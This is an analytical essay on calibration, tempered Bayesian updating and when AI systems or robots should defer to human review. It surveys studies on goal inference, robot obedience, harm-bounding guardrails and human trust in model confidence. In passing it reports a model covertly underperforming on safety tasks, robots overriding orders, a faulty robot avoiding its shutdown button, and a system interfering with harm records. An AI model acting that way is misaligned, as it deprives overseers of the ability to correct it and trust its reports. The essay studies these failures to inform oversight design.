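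Some measures of language models can't detect such an exponent. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) scores a model by the correlation between the changes in its log odds and the changes that Bayes' rule predicts from its own likelihoods. If every change were exactly half the predicted size, the learning rate would be 0.5, but the correlation would still be 1.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, did fit an exponent, though on the number of examples. They gave Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 examples of someone answering questions in the manner of a certain personality, such as a narcissist, and measured how likely the model was to continue in that manner. If each example counted equally, as *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (2024) assumes, the log odds would rise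 in proportion to the number of examples N. Bigelow and colleagues instead let the evidence grow in proportion to

N^(1−α)

where this α is a different quantity from Grether's. With α between 0 and 1, later examples count for less than earlier ones. The predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities on held-out data, averaged over five personalities.

This resembles tempering with a learning rate of N^(−α), which shrinks as examples accumulate. If α were 1/2, a hundred examples would provide only ten times as much evidence as one, as with the η = 1/√n that kept beliefs about the fair coin stable. But the weight of the first example is also fitted, so the fit shows how the weight of evidence changes with N, not whether it is above or below what Bayes' rule requires. The discounting is not necessarily a mistake, because a hundred answers from the same narcissist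 partly repeat one another.

Strong updates on evidence don't guarantee accurate probabilities. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) showed models up to 16 short pieces of evidence about a scientific hypothesis and recorded how far their log odds moved. Every model gave the truth more probability at the end than at the start. But the model whose log odds moved furthest towards the truth, Qwen3 without written-out reasoning, also had the worst Brier score.

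In Murphy's forecasting system, the language model writes down a new probability and a summary of the evidence for and against after each web search. Murphy also built a version that follows Bayes' rule explicitly, using the language model only to estimate how likely each piece of evidence would be under each outcome. This version was less accurate than the one in which the model revises its probability freely. One possible reason is that news reports often repeat each other, so a calculation that treats them as independent counts the same fact several times.

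## Studies of systems that act or defer on their own confidence

An overseer who can't check every answer from an AI system needs a rule for choosing which ones to check. Suppose a missed error costs $500, a review costs $10, and the reviewer finds every error. Accepting an answer is then cheaper than reviewing it when

(chance that the answer is wrong) × (cost of an error) < (cost of a review)

which here means a chance of error below 2%. A system that defers on its own confidence applies this rule with its stated confidence in place of the true chance.

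If the system states 99% confidence for 8,000 answers, the rule accepts all of them, and the overseer expects 80 errors costing $40,000. If only 90% of those answers are right, the 800 errors cost $400,000, while reviewing all 8,000 answers would have cost $80,000. The ordinary reviews won't reveal the problem, because they only cover answers with lower confidence. Checking a random sample of 100 accepted answers probably would reveal it, since the sample would contain about ten errors instead of the expected one.

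### Why average calibration does not protect the accepted answers

Suppose each of 16,000 answers has a 90% chance of being right, but the system randomly assigns 81% confidence to half of them and 99% to the other half. Its average confidence is 90%, equal to its accuracy. The rule then accepts the 8,000 answers whose confidence is too high, and 800 of them are wrong. Taking the most confident of several candidate answers has a similar effect, because it favours overestimates.

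The expected calibration error can miss this too, because it weights each group of answers by its size. If the 8,000 overconfident answers are 1% of a larger set and the rest are perfectly calibrated, the error is only 0.0009.

Even correct calibration at 99% may not be enough. Suppose that 7,600 of the 8,000 answers concern routine questions and include 38 errors, while the other 400 concern unusual questions and include 42. The total of 80 errors is consistent with 99% confidence, but the error rate on unusual questions is 10.5%. For an overseer who mainly needs help with those questions, that rate is high enough that every answer should go to review.

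Temperature scaling, fitted on labelled answers from the same source, can fix the first example by lowering 99% confidence to 90%. It also reduces 81% to 67%, which is too low, but that does no harm here because all the answers now go to review.

All of this assumes that the system works honestly and reports its confidence honestly. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI found that a model did weaker work on some tasks without disclosing it, a failure that calibrating an honest learner does not address.

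### Robots that infer a goal they cannot represent

A robot can infer a person's goal from their actions. It may become confident in one of its hypotheses about the goal even if none of them is correct. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) tried to make a robot learn less from actions that none of its hypotheses explains well.

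Their robot assumes that a person with goal θ chooses an action u with probability

P(u | θ, β) ∝ exp[−β × (cost of u under θ)]

The rationality coefficient β measures how reliably the person picks actions that serve their goal. At β = 0 the person acts at random, so the action carries no information about the goal and the robot keeps its prior. As β grows, the person chooses the best action more consistently.

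β acts as a learning rate. For example, a person wants the robot to carry a cup either low or high, and the cost function is 2 higher for a push in the wrong direction than for one in the right direction. Each downward push multiplies the odds in favour of "low" by e^(2β), which is 7.4 at β = 1 and 2.7 at β = 1/2. Halving β therefore has exactly the same effect here as raising the likelihood to the power 1/2. In general the match is only approximate, because the normalising constant can depend on both θ and β.

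Most earlier methods fixed β in advance, but Bobu and colleagues estimate it together with the goal. Suppose the person cares about something else entirely, and six of ten pushes happen to go down. With β fixed at 1, the odds for "low" are 55 to 1. With β at 0.2, the value that best explains the pushes, the odds are only 2.25 to 1.

Unlike η, β is part of a proper probability model of the person, much as the noise variance is part of a normal model. A robot can therefore learn β, even though empirical Bayes failed to learn η from the data in Grünwald and van Ommen's regression. This lets the robot learn that its hypotheses explain the person's actions badly, as long as the person's unknown goal makes their behaviour look noisy.

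Bobu and colleagues tested this with a robot arm that modelled three features of a movement: its efficiency, its distance from the table and its distance from a laptop. Twelve people guided the arm as it carried a cup of coffee. When they tried to avoid the laptop, the robot inferred the right goal with a high β from ten of the twelve demonstrations. When they tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, a goal the robot could not represent, the robot spread probability almost evenly over the goals it could represent and favoured the lowest values of β.

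The method failed when the missing goal resembled a known one. From a different starting position, some paths that avoided the person also avoided the laptop. The robot inferred from each of these paths, with a high β, that the person cared about the laptop. Combining all twelve demonstrations brought β back down, because the other paths ignored the laptop.

### Learning less from unexplained corrections

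People also correct robots by pushing them during a task, which leaves little time for calculation. For this case Bobu and colleagues estimate β from how efficient the push was:

β = k / [2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)]

Here u is the push, u* is the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount, k is the number of dimensions of the push, and λ is the penalty on effort. A push straight towards the table gives a high β because almost all the effort changes a known feature, while a sideways push that slightly lowers the arm gives a low β.

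The robot then updates the weights that it gives to the features:

new weights = old weights − α × w × (change in the features)

where α is a step size and w is the estimated probability that a known feature explains the push. The older method always uses w = 1. At w = 0 the push teaches the robot nothing. To connect β with w, the researchers used pushes from a separate group of twelve people, for which they knew the right answer.

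Another twelve people took part in the user study. In two tasks the robot carried the cup too high, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. The robot could represent the relevant feature in only one task of each pair. Every participant used both the new method and the older one.

When the robot lacked the feature, the new method brought its movements significantly closer to the desired ones (p = 0.001), and its weights shifted less. When the robot had the feature, neither measure differed significantly between the methods. Participants reported less unintended learning with the new method, but their ratings of whether the robot completed the task or understood what they wanted did not differ significantly.

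This is good evidence that selective discounting works for simple movements, though the study was small and ten of the participants had a technical background. A single learning rate for all the data would have slowed learning from the useful corrections too. The robot avoided learning something false in place of the missing goal, but it did not learn the goal itself.

Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot could stop and ask for help when β is low for every goal. They warn that this signal weakens as the set of goals grows, because some wrong goal will usually explain any single action. The method also can't distinguish a missing goal from a bad model of how people make mistakes.

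A robot can also remain unsure even though the true goal is among those it considers. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes the case where every action that is best for the true goal is also best for another goal. Suppose only action A is best for the true goal, while A, B and C are equally good and best for the other. A person who picks at random among the best actions chooses A with probability 1 under the true goal and 1/3 under the other. Seeing A therefore raises the robot's probability for the true goal from 50% to only 75%, however rational the person is. A robot that waits for 95% confidence would have to keep asking.

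### When a wrong model stops a robot from deferring

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that may disobey orders. The robot estimates a person's preferences from their past orders and takes the action that looks best. If its model is correct and the person sometimes makes mistakes, the ideal robot serves the person better than one that always obeys.

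This can reverse when the model leaves out something the person cares about. Suppose someone values both speed and quiet, but the robot's model includes only speed. After many orders, the robot concludes that the person likes fast plans. When the person then orders a slow, quiet plan, the robot treats the order as a mistake and picks the faster plan.

In simulations with ten possible actions, robots whose models lacked relevant features obeyed less than they should have, and could earn less reward than a blindly obedient robot. Robots whose models had extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than those with the correct model, and still earned more reward than a blindly obedient robot. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend preferring a richer model when in doubt. This advice is in tension with Bobu and colleagues' warning, because a richer model that still lacks the true goal makes that omission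 harder to notice.

Tempering may not change the robot's behaviour. If every order is a choice between two plans and the prior on the value of speed is symmetric around zero, changing η changes the size of the robot's average estimate but never its sign, so the robot still picks the faster plan. Milli and colleagues prove a related result for robots that use the maximum likelihood estimate. They show that assuming the wrong level of human error rescales the estimated preferences but leaves every action the same. For a robot to defer when it is unsure, its decision rule must use the uncertainty, for example by comparing the risk of a mistake with the drawbacks of asking.

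They also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys for an initial period and, for each order, checks whether preferences fitted to that order alone would make the ordered action the best one. They nearly always should if the model has enough features. If too many orders fail the test, the robot obeys from then on. With an initial period of ten orders, this improved the results of robots whose models lacked features and did not worsen the results of the others.

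*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a robot can pass this test and still be dangerous. Suppose its software treats a good action and a bad one as the same action, and always carries out the bad one. If a person keeps ordering the good action, the robot predicts every order perfectly and passes the test, but it carries out the bad action indefinitely, even when the order is to shut down.

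Carey's main example involves a programming error. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ to the person, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a safe action is worth 1. A correctly programmed robot that assigns probability q to θ = 1 expects 2 − 52q from the risky action, so it takes that action only if q is below 1/52. But in 10% of cases, a sign error makes the robot use 2 + 52θ. It then expects at least 2 from the risky action for any q, so it always takes that action, regardless of the evidence or the learning rate.

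When θ = 1 and the robot is faulty, which happens 5% of the time, the person loses 50. Even if everything else went perfectly, the average outcome would be 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 50 = −0.6. Adding a shutdown button doesn't help if the robot decides for itself whether to obey it, because shutting down is worth 0 and the robot expects more from the risky action. Programming the robot to obey the button regardless of its beliefs raises the average to 0.9. But in a version where the faulty robot can avoid the button, it maximises its expected reward by doing so, and the loss returns.

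### A bound on harm from cautious hypotheses

A more cautious system could give extra weight to unlikely hypotheses that predict something terrible. Suppose one hypothesis has a posterior probability of 95% and gives an action a 0.1% chance of causing harm, while another has a posterior probability of 5% and gives it a 50% chance. The average weighted by posterior probability is 2.6%, far below the 50% chance of harm if the second hypothesis is true.

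Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose blocking an action if any sufficiently plausible hypothesis gives it too high a chance of harm. They rank the hypotheses by posterior probability, and keep each one whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and everything ranked above it. If α is below δ times the prior probability of the true hypothesis, then with probability at least 1 − δ, at every time and for every proposed action,

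(true chance of harm) ≤ (highest chance of harm under any hypothesis kept)

The proof does not require independent data. When the true hypothesis generates the data, the inverse of its posterior probability never rises on average, so the chance that this inverse ever grows by a factor of 1/δ is at most δ. The true hypothesis is therefore unlikely ever to become implausible enough to drop out. The no-hypercompression inequality uses the same reasoning for one data set, and the proof extends it to every stage of learning.

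They also prove a simpler bound for independent data. The system picks the hypothesis with the highest product of posterior probability and chance of harm. With enough data, the chance of harm under that hypothesis is at least as high as the true chance. The theorem does not give the amount of data needed.

The guarantee requires a lot of caution. If the true hypothesis has a prior probability of 1% and the overseer wants 95% assurance, α must be below 0.0005, so a hypothesis with a posterior probability of 1 in 2,000 can block an action.

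Bengio and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated game with ten actions and 1,024 equally likely hypotheses about their rewards. A reward above a certain level caused an explosion that ended the game. With α close to 0, the guardrail blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions but also little reward. With middling values of α, the guardrail did about as well as one that used the average chance of harm. The bound gives no assurance in this game unless α is below about 0.001.

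At larger values of α, the guardrail overestimated the chance of harm more often than the theorem requires. But for actions with a true 50% chance of harm, it usually underestimated that chance. The frequent overestimates came from safer actions, so the overall rate of overestimation was a poor guide to how the guardrail performed in the cases where it mattered most.

### Could tempering replace the true hypothesis?

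The bound requires a true hypothesis with positive prior probability. Without one, beliefs may never converge, as in the fair coin example. Bengio and colleagues do not consider tempering, but part of their proof extends to it.

If the true hypothesis is in the set, the proof also works for any fixed η between 0 and 1. If it isn't, but the data are independent and η is no higher than the critical learning rate from Grünwald and van Ommen's analysis, the proof can use the best-fitting hypothesis instead. That hypothesis then probably never drops out. But the resulting bound is on the chance of harm according to that hypothesis, which may be far below the true chance.

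In the running example, suppose harm occurs when the next observation exceeds μ by more than 3. The true chance of harm is 6.7%, because the true standard deviation is 2. Under the best-fitting hypothesis, which assumes a standard deviation of 1, the chance is 0.13%. With η = 0.25, the posterior for θ has the right spread, but even under a hypothesis three posterior standard deviations above μ, the chance is only 0.8%. A guardrail with a threshold of 1% would probably allow the action.

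Tempering can help when some hypothesis overestimates the chance of harm. Suppose harm occurs when the fair coin lands heads, the hypotheses are again 0.4 and 0.6, and α is 1%. After 10,000 tosses, Bayes' rule has discarded the 0.6 hypothesis in about 45% of data sets, and the guardrail then estimates the chance of harm at 40%, below the true 50%. With η = 1/√n, tempering almost always keeps both hypotheses, and the guardrail uses the cautious estimate of 60%.

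No learning rate can separate hypotheses that fit the data equally well. Bengio and colleagues give the example of "harm occurred" and "the system recorded harm", which make the same predictions until something interferes with the records. A small α keeps both hypotheses in the set, and a system could then avoid interfering with the records if doing so would be harm under the first hypothesis.

### Sets of distributions instead of single hypotheses

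Infra-Bayesianism weakens the assumption that some hypothesis is exactly true. Vanessa Kosoy and a co-author introduced it in 2020 on the online forum LessWrong. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and it is true if the real distribution always lies in the set.

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) gives the example of a household robot. Fixed probabilities may describe the robot's own movements quite well, but people are hard to predict, and their behavior may depend on what the robot did before. A set of probability distributions can cover this behavior without containing a full model of each person. The true distribution may change within the set, even in response to the learner's past actions.

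The learner values an action by its worst expected reward over the set:

value of an action = minimum, over distributions in the set, of its expected reward

For example, a hypothesis might be only that the probability of heads lies between 0.4 and 0.6. For a fair coin, this remains true however many times the coin is tossed. A bet that pays 1 on heads has a worst-case value of 0.4, so a learner who relies on this hypothesis would prefer a certain payment of 0.45. The bet is worth 0.5, so the learner gives up 0.05 on average each time.

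Appel and Kosoy's bounds compare the learner's total reward with what the best action would guarantee in the worst case. If several hypotheses are true, the learner does about as well as the most favourable of them guarantees. This is useful because a hypothesis that allows a very wide set of possibilities is always true but guarantees almost nothing. In tasks with a limited number of situations and actions, the bound on the average shortfall falls in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds. Running a hundred times as many rounds therefore reduces the bound tenfold, while an earlier bound would fall less than fivefold.

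These guarantees still require at least one set to contain the truth, and the designer has to choose sets that are wide enough for safety but narrow enough to be useful. Because the guarantees compare the learner with a worst case, a learner can meet them and still pass up good opportunities forever. Appel and Kosoy explain that when the learner is instead compared with the best action in hindsight, which is a more demanding standard, a shortfall that grows exponentially with the length of the task can be unavoidable.

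Computation is another obstacle. Their algorithm for learning over many steps is not efficient, and they left open whether an efficient one can match its bound. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) studies efficiency for simpler decision problems. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) reports an advantage in the worst case, the approach's target, but this doesn't imply better results in typical cases.

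A learner of this kind would give an overseer a range of probabilities instead of a single number. Under the deferral rule at the start of this section, a range of 0.5% to 10% for the chance of error would send the answer to review, because the upper end exceeds 2%. The rule is safer as long as the range is right, but it may give the reviewer far more work.

### How people use an AI's confidence

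A well-calibrated system can still mislead people if they don't understand how sure it is. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to read explanations from three language models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o) and estimate the chance that each answer was right. Participants never saw the probability that the model gave to the answer.

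Participants generally overestimated the models' accuracy when they read ordinary explanations. They were also bad at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given one right and one wrong answer chosen at random, the models' own probabilities ranked the right one higher 75% to 78% of the time. Participants' estimates did so only 59% to 60% of the time, and guessing would give 50%.

In a second experiment, the explanations varied in length and expressed low, medium or high confidence. People responded sensibly to phrases such as "I am not sure", but longer explanations made them more confident without helping them judge the answers. They ranked a right answer above a wrong one 54% of the time with long explanations, and 57% when they saw only the answer and a phrase about certainty.

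Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's internal probability. In these cases, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. This suggests that matching wording to confidence would help, although nobody in the experiment used a system that did so consistently. The experiment used only words to express confidence, so it doesn't show how people would respond to a figure such as 90%.

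On the multiple-choice questions, participants also gave their own answers after seeing the model's. Matching the wording to the model's confidence improved their estimates but not the accuracy of these answers, probably because most participants lacked the knowledge to find a better one. They agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right on 33% of the questions and the model was right on 39%.

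The deferral rule therefore needs to include the reviewer's ability:

(chance of an error) × (cost of an error) × (share of errors the reviewer corrects) < (cost of a review)

If the reviewer corrects only half of the errors, the overseer in the first example should accept answers with up to a 4% chance of being wrong. If reviewers introduce more errors than they correct, as these participants did when they overruled the model, review makes the answers worse even if it is free. The study's models are now old and its participants were not experts, so the figures may not apply to specialists who check current systems. But as models improve, reviewers who can reliably correct them will probably become harder to find.

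An overseer can also combine the two judgments instead of choosing between them. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2024) does this by giving more weight to the more confident one. Suppose a question has two possible answers. The AI gives one of them 99%, a person gives the other 90%, and their errors are independent. With an even prior, the AI's judgment gives odds of 99 to 1 for its answer and the person's gives 9 to 1 against it, so the combined odds are 11 to 1 in its favour, or about 92%. But if the AI is right only 90% of the time when it states 99%, the two judgments should cancel out, leaving a combined probability of 50%.
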